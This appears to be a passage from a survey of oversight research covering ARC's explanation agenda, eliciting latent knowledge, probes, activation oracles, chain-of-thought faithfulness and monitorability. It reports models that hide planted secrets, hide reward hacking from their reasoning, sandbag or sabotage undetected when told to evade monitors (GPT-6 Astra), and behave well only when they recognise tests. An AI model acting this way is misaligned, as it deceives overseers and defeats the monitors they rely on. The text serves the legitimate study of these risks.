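Anyone can refute P(C) by showing one input that breaks it, but there may be no short proof that no such input exists. If the verifier had to be right about all circuits instead of 99 per cent, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that every true claim of this form has a short proof. Neyman and his colleagues don't believe that. Their verifier's task is easier because it only has to detect structure that might produce the property. For example, a circuit that leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest has about a 37 per cent chance of having property P.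 The verifier may accept every such circuit, including those without the property, because few random circuits have this structure.

If the conjecture is true, V is something like a proof checker for heuristic arguments. That would not show how to find the advice π, and the conjecture might be true because of some trick that has little to do with structure. If the conjecture is false, ARC might stop believing that neural networks are explainable in its sense and change direction, unless the problem was in the wording. Earlier wordings did fail. One was about circuits that always return 1, and a verifier could ignore the advice and try a few inputs instead.

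### Truths that may have no reason

In the discussion under *A computational no-coincidence principle*, one reader argued that most mathematical truths have no explanation shorter than checking them. The reader's example was the fact that some arbitrary program stops after exactly 100 steps. On this view, mathematicians think otherwise because they study the few statements beautiful enough to have a shorter explanation.

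Neyman's side accepted in a reply that ordinary coincidences need no reason. There are 1,024 statements ten bits long, and if each has a 1 per cent chance of being true, about ten will be true by chance. The principle covers only coincidences so improbable that not even one would be expected among all the statements of a given length, and property P was chosen to be this improbable. Neyman's side also reported that in experiments on small circuits with property P, the structure responsible was obvious at a glance. It is not known whether this continues for large circuits, and many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false.

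David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, raises the Hadamard conjecture as a harder case in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). The conjecture is that for every multiple of four there is a square grid with that many rows, filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but Matolcsi reports that he and his colleagues could find no simple argument for it. Anyone who accepts the no-coincidence principle has to say either that the conjecture is false or that it is true for a reason everyone has missed.

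Two papers extend the formal conjecture. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, looked for a version about neural networks. Such a version needs a baseline for what counts as coincidence, which random networks can provide if their outputs are nearly independent. They proved that wide random networks have this property exactly when the function applied at each neuron is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, with one further assumption, a slightly weakened version of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. The first result brings the conjecture closer to the systems people want to oversee, but neither result makes the original conjecture more likely to be true.

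### Estimating without sampling

Since 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has had a more practical test. Its researchers try to estimate a network's average output from its weights at least as accurately as running it on random inputs would for the same amount of computing time. ARC's *Competing with sampling* calls the belief that this is always possible the *matching sampling principle*.

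The estimate has to be *mechanistic*, a word that ARC has not fully defined. Roughly, the estimator is not allowed to assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network has about a million possible inputs, there is a simple argument for expecting its average output to be 0, and it returns 1 on all hundred inputs tested. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator with no other information would put it at about 0.0001, because it would still assume an average of 0 for the untested inputs. To do better, it needs an explanation of why the network returns 1.

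This rule makes sense because a model that behaves well only when it is being tested would also have a good record on tested inputs. An explanation can also reveal events too rare to find by sampling. If a catastrophe requires three independent failures, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find one case, but estimating the three failures separately takes about three million runs.

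Let M_θ(c, x) be the output of a network with weights θ, given a context c and a random input x. The principle says that for every θ there is an explanation π, not much longer than θ, with which an estimator G achieves

𝔼_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − 𝔼_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · 𝔼_c[Var_x M_θ(c, x)],

in about the time it takes to run the network 1/ε² times. The right-hand side is the average squared error of sampling with that many runs. At ε = 0.01, for example, G has to match 10,000 samples.

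Without the context c, π could simply contain the answer, just as a short translation can contain the one fact that an interpreter wants to find in a program. Because c is random, π has to help with typical questions. But the principle guarantees nothing about a single question that someone has deliberately picked, such as whether a particular backdoor exists. A later comment from ARC suggests that a specific question of n bits may need n more bits of advice.

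The principle is also only a claim that π exists. A second version adds an explaining algorithm that monitors training and produces π in time proportional to the training time. If finding the explanation took as much compute as training the network, developers would need twice as much in total, which ARC considers a small burden for avoiding catastrophe. Christiano wanted the same kind of constant factor between a universal overseer and the computation it oversees.

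### Results on random networks

The clearest results so far concern networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (May 2026) presented a method for *multilayer perceptrons*, simple networks in which each layer multiplies its inputs by weights and applies a fixed function to the results. Without running the network on any actual input, the method starts from the distribution of inputs and works out an approximate distribution for each layer in turn. It tracks averages, how pairs of neurons vary together, and some relationships among larger groups.

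The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, for a fixed depth and wide enough networks, the method is in theory faster than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions beat sampling across compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. They sometimes reached the same error with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic operations. The method still often took longer to run, because nobody had optimised it for the hardware.

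It did even better on rare events. With the same amount of arithmetic as N samples, it sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/N to within 30 per cent. If N is a million, such an event has a probability of 1 in 100 million, and there is only a 1 per cent chance that it would appear in the samples even once. The researchers also trained one network to imitate another using these estimates in place of samples, which worked, but no better than ordinary training.

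The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes similar methods for several mathematical problems with random structure. In earlier experiments on rare outputs, summarised in the talk *Low probability estimation*, methods that used a model's internals beat naive sampling.

None of this yet helps an overseer much, because a random network hasn't learned anything. The method drops the more complicated relationships between neurons, which are usually negligible when the weights are random. Training can make some of them important, and the estimator would then need advice about which to keep. By late 2025, ARC had made what it called substantial progress on networks with two layers of weights where only the second is trained, but it had not solved that case. According to the personal account from ARC, its researchers don't fully understand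 a single non-trivial problem in which someone has to identify structure and give it to an estimator, and continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

### Facts that a network cannot explain

Matolcsi's main objection is that much of what a network does has no explanation inside the network. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, which its weights do not contain. Anyone explaining the model has to accept this *empirical regularity* without explaining it. But if they can also accept "the model behaves nicely when asked to" without explaining it, their explanation is useless for detecting a model that only pretends to behave.

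The opposite mistake is to explain too much. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has never connected the two. A search that rewards deep explanations might use up its resources rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity and never reach the part of the model that matters for safety. Matolcsi thought the search would have to aim at what the model itself knows, and doubted that anyone could define this. A definition would require settling what it means to ascribe knowledge to a computation, a question the programme was supposed to avoid.

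One critic gave the full plan about a 0 per cent chance of working, while his colleagues usually said 10 to 20 per cent. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) recommended his critique to readers in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*.

A 2026 reply, from a researcher who had returned to ARC, narrows the exception for brute facts. ARC had once been willing to treat some logical facts, such as the value of a queen in chess, as regularities that need no explanation. It now aims to explain everything about a purely computational system. For example, given a chess program and its opponent, an estimator should predict how much losing the queen lowers the program's chance of winning more accurately than someone who plays out many games. Only facts about the outside data remain unexplained, and the search favors simple ones, such as "Obama follows Barack." The claim "This model always behaves nicely"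 is about as complicated as the model itself, so the search should instead favor an explanation in terms of the model's workings.

The reply makes the programme easier to refute, because a failure on a chess program could no longer be excused as an empirical regularity. The reply doesn't show that the preference for simple facts will separate harmless regularities from dangerous ones in a model trained on real data. ARC has postponed that problem until it can explain purely computational systems.

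### Explanations that no person understands

Even if ARC succeeded completely, people would not be able to read its explanations. ARC expects the explanation of a network to be as large as the network and possibly just as incomprehensible. A program would read the explanation and return a number, such as the probability that the model causes a catastrophe. Developers could then train the model to lower that number.

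For questions of this kind, the overseer arguably meets every requirement of universality. Dominance compares the overseer's estimates, whether or not anyone on the team understands them. If the explanation gains a fact each time the model learns one, a plan that relies on chemistry unknown to people should still raise the estimated probability of catastrophe. ARC's researchers call an overseer that keeps up in this way "epistemically competitive".

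But someone first has to turn the question into mathematics. An estimator can't calculate whether the third paragraph copies another book until someone defines copying in terms of the network's computations. Without that definition, the explanation resembles Christiano's matrix with unlabelled rows. It may contain the fact, but nobody on the team can state it. Only stated beliefs count, so the overseer still needs a bridging hypothesis.

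The same difficulty arises with catastrophic outputs. ARC imagines a second AI system that examines the model's outputs and flags catastrophic ones, but a model cleverer than this system might learn to fool it. Researchers therefore hoped to use the explanation to recognise outputs that look good for an unusual reason, such as the model having tampered with the cameras that watch a diamond. This approach is called *mechanistic anomaly detection*. According to the ARC researcher's account, nobody has turned it into a well-defined conjecture.

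Even a machine may be unable to check the explanation. In the version of the matching sampling principle that includes training, the estimator uses its advice without checking it, and any guarantee of accuracy comes from the algorithm that produced the advice. A developer could then have good reason to believe a model is dangerous, and train it to be safer, even though nobody could say what the model would have done or why.

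## Telling what a model knows from what people would believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge*, the 2021 report by Christiano and colleagues, sets a weaker goal than ascription universality. An overseer only needs truthful answers to plain questions, such as whether a diamond is still in its vault, when the model clearly has the answer already. The overseer doesn't have to match every reasonable ascription or learn how the model worked out the answer, and events that people have no words for can stay unexplained.

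### The vault and its reporter

In the report's main example, an AI system operates the locks, sensors and other machinery of a vault that holds a diamond. Its central part is a *predictor*, which takes recent camera footage and a proposed series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system considers many such plans and carries out the one whose predicted footage people would rate best. Some plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. Such a plan might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or feed the camera a false picture, and its predicted footage would look perfect.

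More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on installing sensors faster than the system finds ways to fool them. They would rather question the predictor, because it could hardly forecast the footage from a tampered camera unless it had in some way predicted the tampering.

The obvious method is to add a *reporter*, an extra output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions in words. Developers train the reporter on simple episodes, where people can be sure what happened, and hope it also answers truthfully about complicated ones.

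The reporter could learn either of two rules. A *direct translator* finds the part of the predictor's calculations that tracks the diamond and puts it into words. For example, if the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator looks up where the diamond is and checks whether that point is inside the vault. A *human simulator* uses only the actions and the footage, and answers with what a person who saw them would believe.

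| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | The theft | No | No |
| A thief tapes a photograph over the lens, then takes it | A hand, then a still picture | No | No |
| A thief alters the camera's signal undetectably, then takes it | The diamond | No | Yes |
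| An undetectable fault removes the diamond from the picture | An empty pedestal | Yes | No |

People can label the first three cases correctly, and both rules give the right answers there, so training on such cases does not favour the translator. Labelling mistakes even favour the simulator. If people mislabel 20 of 10,000 episodes, a simulator that copies their mistakes scores 100 per cent, while the translator scores 99.8.

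### Attempts to train the translator

Christiano and colleagues test proposals with a game. A builder suggests a way to train the reporter, and a breaker describes a possible case in which it fails. One plausible failure is enough to reject a proposal. They use this strict standard because a method that works on current systems might fail soon after systems surpass people, when there may be little time to find another.

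One proposal is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool observers, and then label the episode. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, but an observer checks only flaws 7, 12 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. In training, a reporter that simulates the observer gives the wrong answer for this episode, while the translator gives the right one.

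The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer, who checks all hundred flaws. This reporter does as well as the translator on every trick a person could devise. It fails later, when the AI system uses a fact about transistors that no person knows. Letting AI assistants teach the operator more science narrows this gap in knowledge but may not close it, because explaining what a network has learned can take far more work than training it.

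Other proposals try to penalize the simulator more than the translator, for example by penalizing the reporter for computing time. To answer a single question, the simulator may have to reason through a person's whole picture of the world, while the translator can reuse what the predictor has already worked out. But if the predictor uses 10^13 variables, finding the diamond among them may take a lot of computation, and the reasoning that people need for the training episodes may be fairly easy.

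Another proposal penalises the reporter according to how much of the predictor's calculation it waits for before answering. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and leaves a painted screen in front of the camera, and the screen tears an hour later. The translator can report that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft. The simulator has to wait until the predictor has calculated the tear, because only then will people realise that something is wrong.

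The breaker's counterexample is a thief who tampers with the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. Once the predictor has worked out the tampering, it is settled that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether the thief will take it. A reporter can save time by stopping as soon as it can show either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so, and then reporting that the diamond is safe.

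Each of the report's proposals has a counterexample in the game, though the penalties narrow the range of cases in which training would produce the simulator. In 2021 Christiano estimated a chance of perhaps 50 per cent that the problem can be solved in the worst case.

### What counts as knowing

Christiano and colleagues don't formally define knowledge in the report. They postpone the need for a definition by looking only for blatant failures. In a convincing counterexample, the question is about something in the outside world, with visible effects that people roughly understand. The model can predict how people use the relevant words. Some feature of its computation also tracks the fact, which improves the model's predictions. A predictor meets all these conditions if it forecasts every frame of the fake diamond because part of its computation tracks the swap. Christiano and colleagues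 don't claim that the conditions are necessary for knowledge.

The last condition resembles Christiano's earlier question about what an output depends on, and it is just as hard to apply to primes and other purely mathematical topics.

The conditions can still apply when the model's concepts differ from people's. Suppose a model describes the world as constantly changing physical fields, and someone asks whether this is the chair they sat on a minute ago. The model may have no concept of a lasting object, but the answer should be yes if the chair has stayed where it was. If someone has replaced it with a carefully chosen copy, it would be clearly wrong to answer that nothing has happened to the chair.

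In a harder case, people believe that miasma, or bad air, causes influenza, while the model knows about viruses. If ten guests catch the flu at a party, the model should say that miasma was present, because people use the word for a pattern that has a real cause. If someone poisoned the guests instead, the model should say that there was no miasma. Christiano and colleagues wouldn't count a mistake here as a decisive failure, because "miasma" is too vague.

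They also accept some answers that a universal overseer could not give. For example, if tiny machines in Bob's brain make him say "7" when someone asks for a random number, the reporter may call his choice random, since people have no better account of such choices. But if the machines make him say that Paris is the capital of France, the reporter must not answer that he learned this at school. They hope that people can stay safe with answers to questions people already understand, and leave harder questions to their wiser future selves.

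### Probes for truth

A direct translator has to read a network's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing a text. The usual tool is a probe. But a probe for truth normally learns from statements that people have labelled true or false, so it could learn to detect what people believe.

In 2022 Burns and colleagues proposed *contrast-consistent search*, which needs no labels. It writes each question out twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and looks for a probe that minimises

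(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

Here p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities the probe gives to the two versions. The first term is small if they add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its denial. The second term rules out the easy solution of giving every statement a probability of 50 per cent. The hope was that few properties in the activations other than truth would behave this way.

Farquhar and colleagues proved in 2023 that a probe can pass the same test by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, it could give 1 to the "yes" version and 0 to the "no" version of every question that mentions an animal, and do the reverse for all other questions. Both terms would then be zero for every question, but the probe's answers would show only which questions mention animals. A probe that tracks what most people believe would also pass this test, as well as other tests of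 coherence. A simple probe can't compute every such property, so the proof doesn't show which one it will find in practice. In experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, such methods tended to pick out whatever was most prominent in the activations.

Probes can do better with labels. Mallen and Belrose, in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), studied models trained to make systematic errors. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), linear probes could recover the correct answer from the activations even when the model's output was wrong. But researchers could score the probes only because they knew the correct answers, and the people a human simulator would imitate knew them too.

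### Facts that a model was trained to withhold

Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a fact that only they know. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of language model to use a fact but deny knowing it. One gives hints about a secret word, another follows a Base64-encoded instruction, and the third tailors its advice to the user's gender. Separate tests confirmed that the models had learned to use their secrets.

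A smaller language model then tried to guess each secret, with or without help from various techniques. *Black-box* techniques use only a model's inputs and outputs. *White-box* techniques also use its activations, for example by checking which words already score highest at a middle layer.

The best techniques were black-box. When researchers wrote the opening of a confession and let the model continue it, or had the model write the user's next message, the guesser succeeded over 90 per cent of the time for the encoded instruction and for gender. Neither technique worked well for the secret word. White-box techniques gave smaller improvements and also helped little with the word. One reason is that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, and then its activations may contain no trace of it.

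The way researchers plant a fact can also make it unnaturally easy to find. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), an earlier proof of concept, had found both kinds of technique effective on the secret-word game. In a draft of the larger study, the researchers trained the word and gender models without mixing in unrelated conversations. This left patterns in the activations that made white-box techniques look unrealistically good at finding the word.

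In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) used Chinese models whose developers had trained them to censor subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, rather than planting anything themselves. These models often give false answers but are occasionally truthful, which suggests that they have the facts. The test has 90 questions and more than 1,500 facts.

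One model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, gave 26 per cent of the facts over ten answers to each question. After the researchers trained it to be honest on unrelated subjects, it gave 73 per cent. That training contained nothing about the censored subjects, so the facts must have come from the model. Showing a model 16 truthful answers to other questions also worked well, perhaps mostly because a long context makes refusals less likely. No technique removed every false answer. Having the model write the user's next message had worked very well on two of the planted secrets, but here it lowered the model's honesty score.

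The censored models were also good at detecting their own falsehoods. When researchers asked a model whether its answer, presented as another system's work, was accurate, it judged almost as well as an uncensored model. Asking a model directly about its last answer was less reliable, and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking confessed more often after truthful answers than after false ones. Probes trained on unrelated statements did nearly as well as self-classification for this model, but worse for the larger Qwen3-32B.

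The two experiments get their ground truth from different sources. For the censored models, GPT-4.1-mini supplied the facts and a third model checked them. A detector that reports what a well-informed outsider believes would therefore score as well as one that reports what the censored model knows. The planted secrets are a better test in this respect, because a person who saw only the model's refusal could not name its secret. But the researchers are in the position of the vault's human operator, and every secret is something a person could think of. Success therefore doesn't show that the technique would reveal an undiscovered fact about transistors.

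### Models that answer questions about activations

Overseers would want to ask many questions about a model, but each probe is built to answer only one. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer any question about another model's activations. An *activation oracle* is a copy of the model under study with some extra training. Researchers add activations from the original model to the oracle's own at marked places in its prompt, then ask something like "Is this a positive sentiment?"

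The oracles learned from about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the instructions that the model was following, yes-or-no questions from existing datasets, and requests for the words just before or after the text that produced the activations. Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models with planted facts, though the oracles had never trained on activations from such models.

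| Test | Activation oracle | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded instruction | 59% | 52%, best earlier white-box technique |
| Secret word | 21% | 4%, best earlier white-box technique |
| Facts about invented people, open models | about 14% | about 5%, same model without oracle training |

The third test gives the model only an invented person's name and asks the oracle for a fact about that person, such as their favourite food. The oracle can't pass by reconstructing the input text, because the answer isn't in it. For Claude Haiku 3.5, the oracle scored 35 per cent, but the additional training data made no clear difference for that model.

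Nearly four in five answers about the secret word were still wrong, and the oracles often guess without expressing doubt because nobody trained them to express it. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a test of released oracles on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. Calibration training might help with the guessing, but it requires questions with known answers.

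An oracle can also learn not to report a fact. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained oracles on activations from models that were hiding a word, and found that this made the oracles worse at finding that word. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the ordinary model named the hidden word 94 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for oracles trained on models that hid a different word and 35 per cent for those trained on a model hiding the same word. The differences were smaller for models trained to refuse more strictly.

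Probes could still find the word inside the failing oracle, so the fault lay in how the oracle turned its activations into an answer. The 94 per cent is probably too optimistic, because these models had trained on nothing but the word game. The drop matters more for the vault, where developers would train the reporter on the same predictor it has to report on. Bersia and Gaintseva discovered the blind spot because they had chosen the word themselves.

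Researchers have started to ask oracles questions that matter more for safety. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses one to test whether a model believes it is in an evaluation or in real use. The researchers ask with the two options in both orders and average the results to cancel out any preference for the last option. An answer of "evaluation" might still reflect only signs of a test in the prompt, which a person could also spot, rather than the model's belief. To tell the two apart, researchers would need cases in which the model's belief differs from what the prompt suggests, and some way to know that it does.

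### Explanations tested by reconstruction

A newer method seems not to need someone who knows the answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two language models together. A *verbalizer* describes an activation in words, and a *reconstructor* is trained to recover the activation from the description alone. The verbalizer gets a higher reward when the reconstruction is closer to the original activation, so the activation replaces a human label as the standard for comparison.

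The resulting descriptions contain a lot of information and many false statements. Lek, Xia and colleagues examined four released systems of this kind in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026). A language model that saw only the description could pick the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time. Yet the text contradicted or did not support between 76 and 93 per cent of the descriptions' claims. In one case, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the names in the description were "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

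When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three models, invented claims and badly written passages became more common as the reconstructions improved. A wrong name can earn a reward if it helps the reconstructor detect that the text is correcting somebody's name. Descriptions from a related method can also identify an activation without containing much true information about it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that these descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, but simple probes were better at classifying those activations.

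The reward can also miss true information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, each at a distance of 1 from the centre. The reconstructor has to name one direction, and its loss is the squared distance from the right one. If μ is the average of the directions that a description leaves open, the best expected loss is

2 − 2‖μ‖.

The description "east or west" rules out half the possibilities, but because east and west average to zero, the loss is 2 with or without it, and the verbalizer gets no reward for it. Lek and colleagues instead have the reconstructor clean up a noisy copy of the activation, and "east or west" does help with that task. In their tests, this kept much of the gain in useful information and slowed the growth in invented claims, but the new reward still doesn't measure whether a claim is true.

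Their measure of invention also depends on a ground truth, the text that the model was reading. A language model judged whether that text supported each claim. If a description correctly reported something that the model had inferred but the text didn't state, such as that the writer was lying, the judge would have to mark it as unsupported. The singer's false names are clearly inventions. To tell which of the other unsupported claims were invented, someone would already have to know what the model had inferred.

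## How well explanations of present models match their computations

An overseer who knew everything a model had inferred would still have to find out which inferences led to its answer. If a model grades job applications and can infer each applicant's age, for example, the overseer needs to know whether age affected the grades. An explanation is *faithful* if it names the factors that produced the output, and a clear and sensible explanation can be unfaithful.

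Researchers can test whether an explanation is faithful without knowing beforehand how the model works. They change one factor in the input, see whether the output changes, and check whether the explanation named that factor. If a grade falls when only the date of birth changes, then age affected the grade, and an explanation that mentions only experience and exam results is unfaithful. But each experiment covers only one factor, and researchers have to think of that factor first.

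### Hints that models use without mentioning them

Reasoning models write a *chain of thought*, their working in ordinary language, before they answer. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether the chain of thought reveals what influenced the answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The six kinds of hint included a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option, an answer hidden in the question's metadata, and an answer that supposedly came from unauthorised access to a system. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched to the hinted answer, its chain of thought mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time on average. For DeepSeek R1, the figure was 39 per cent.

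They also trained a model on tasks with a scoring flaw that rewarded wrong answers. The model learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99 per cent of prompts, but on most tasks it mentioned the flaw less than 2 per cent of the time. Informed oversight is meant to prevent this kind of omission, where the model leaves out that it gave an answer because it scores well despite being wrong.

Some switches have nothing to do with the hint, since a model may answer the same question differently on a second run. Suppose a model switches to the hinted option on 220 of 1,000 questions, and would have switched on 20 of those 220 without the hint. If it mentions the hint in 55 of the 220 cases, the measured rate is 25 per cent. Among the 200 switches the hint caused, the rate could be as high as 27.5 per cent, which is too small a difference to change the conclusion.

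*Lie to Me*, a 2026 paper on reasoning models, also describes older tests that alter the chain of thought itself by cutting it short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing it. If the answer stays the same after researchers delete half the chain of thought, the model probably wasn't relying on that half. Such tests show whether a model uses the reasoning it writes, but an overseer also needs to know whether that reasoning leaves out anything the model used.

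According to *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced the answer. For example, if the hint is a professor's opinion that the answer is A, it might lead a model to look for points in favour of A, and those points might then lead it to choose A. Every written step would have affected the answer, and only the reason for looking for those points would be missing. This seems a fair defence of the chain of thought as a partial explanation, but a partial explanation is less useful to an overseer because the missing reason may be the one that counts against the answer.

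*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026) reports that disclosure also depends on where and how a hint reaches the model. A high disclosure rate for one kind of hint is therefore weak evidence about another. An overseer who must know every reason also needs much more than a high average rate. If an answer depends on five factors, and a model mentions each one 90 per cent of the time independently of the others, it mentions all five only 59 per cent of the time.

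### Reasoning that a model cannot do without

*When chain of thought is necessary, language models struggle to evade monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) argues that hint tests may make written reasoning look worse than it is on harder tasks, because a model can copy a hinted answer without writing out any reasoning. A standard language model does a limited number of successive computation steps before it produces each *token*, a word or part of a word. If a task needs more steps, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, and anyone reading along can see them too. A model planning complicated sabotage would therefore have difficulty keeping the whole plan out of its written reasoning.

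This is a good reason to read chains of thought, but it applies only to the steps that the model has to write. A model that can't do a long multiplication without writing out the digits can still leave out why it chose to multiply those two numbers.

Developers have to check how far the argument holds for each new model. They measure *monitorability*, or how well someone can detect a given kind of behaviour from what the model writes. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra stated that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations undetected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage that OpenAI's internal monitors missed. OpenAI had earlier reported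 that reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought.

OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking text, and suggested that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That would fit Emmons and colleagues' argument. However, The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as reporting lower monitorability "across most output token lengths", so the decline isn't confined to short outputs. The evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade, so it shows much less about what Astra does unprompted than about what it can do when instructed.

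OpenAI also reported that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. If the flags depend partly on the chain of thought, it is hard to know how much of this drop reflects better behaviour. For example, if both models misbehaved in 100 tasks, and monitors caught 80 cases for Sol but only 40 for Astra, the number of flags would halve even though Astra behaved no better than Sol.

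Changes in design could weaken the argument further, because reading the chain of thought helps an overseer only while developers keep building models that need to write one. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a *looped* transformer, a network that runs its activity through the same layers repeatedly, which lets it do more computation before it has to write anything. Several safety experts worried more about other companies taking the technique further than about its effect on Astra. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

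### Tracing the computation

Researchers can also try to explain an answer from a model's internal activity. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) introduced a way to do this:

1. Researchers train a *cross-layer transcoder*, a component that imitates some of the model's layers using units that are easier to interpret, called *features*. One feature might respond to numbers near 60, for example.
2. They substitute it for those layers, which gives a more readable *replacement model*.
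3. They trace how the features affect one another and the answer on one particular prompt. The result is an *attribution graph*.
4. They change the corresponding activity in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

The last step is important because the replacement model might get the same answer in a different way, and because a flexible enough translation can fit almost any algorithm to a network.

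A model's explanation can differ greatly from its computation, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. It gives the right answer, 95. When researchers ask how it got there, it describes adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the one, and then adding the tens. But the attribution graph shows two paths that together give 95. One estimates that the total is near 92, and the other uses the 6 and the 9 to determine that the last digit is 5.

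The model learned to add by getting sums right and learned to describe addition from text written by people, and nothing made the two agree. Its explanation is the kind a human simulator would give in the vault example. The difference is harmless here, but it could matter to someone who wants to predict the model's mistakes. If the model picks the number ending in 5 that is closest to its estimate, an estimate of 89 would give 85. An overseer who believed the model's explanation about carrying would have no reason to expect that error.

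In another example, a user asked for the result of a calculation that included the cosine of a large number, and suggested that the answer was 4. The model couldn't work out the cosine. The next step was to multiply it by 5, so the model worked backwards from 4 and wrote 0.8 as though it had calculated the cosine. The written steps look like ordinary arithmetic, and only the graph shows that the user's suggestion determined them.

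Attribution graphs can also miss parts of a model's computation. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line about a man grabbing a carrot, and it ended the next line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the next line. In a test on 25 randomly chosen poems, adding a feature for another word at that point made the model end the line with that word 70 per cent of the time. But *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), which tests on open models the claim that models plan their rhymes, points out that the researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems. Either the transcoder missed the others or the model doesn't always plan. Similarly, an overseer who finds no sign of a reason can't tell whether the model didn't have that reason or the graph missed it.

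"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" estimates that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts tried, and its published examples are among those successes. Understanding a graph took a few hours, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. Graphs are valuable because they can prove that a stated explanation is false, but they fall far short of listing all of a model's reasons.

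### Words that a model is ready to say

An attribution graph takes hours to interpret, and a probe tests only a proposition that someone has already thought of. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced the *Jacobian lens*, which avoids both problems by turning a model's activity at one point into a ranked list of words. Researchers can read the list without having a question in mind.

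To build the lens, they calculate how a small change in the activity at layer ℓ would affect the activity at the final layer, both at the current word and at later ones. They average this effect over 1,000 texts to get a matrix J_ℓ. For an activity h_ℓ, the scores of the words are then

softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)),

where W_U is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final activity into scores for words, norm rescales the activity, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Averaging removes effects that are peculiar to one text. What remains is the set of words that the activity generally makes the model more likely to say, whether or not it says them this time.

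When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five, words such as "halfway" and "done" appeared in the lens, although neither the prompt nor the output contained them. In safety tests, the lens showed "leverage" and "panic" when the model's answers did not openly express either. It also showed "secretly" and "trick" in a model trained to write malicious code.

The most useful result for faithfulness comes from cases where a model recognised that it was being tested. In these cases, the lens sometimes showed "fake" or "fictional". When researchers removed the corresponding activity, hidden malicious behaviour could appear. This shows that the model had behaved well partly because it recognised the test, a reason that an overseer who looked only at its behaviour would have missed.

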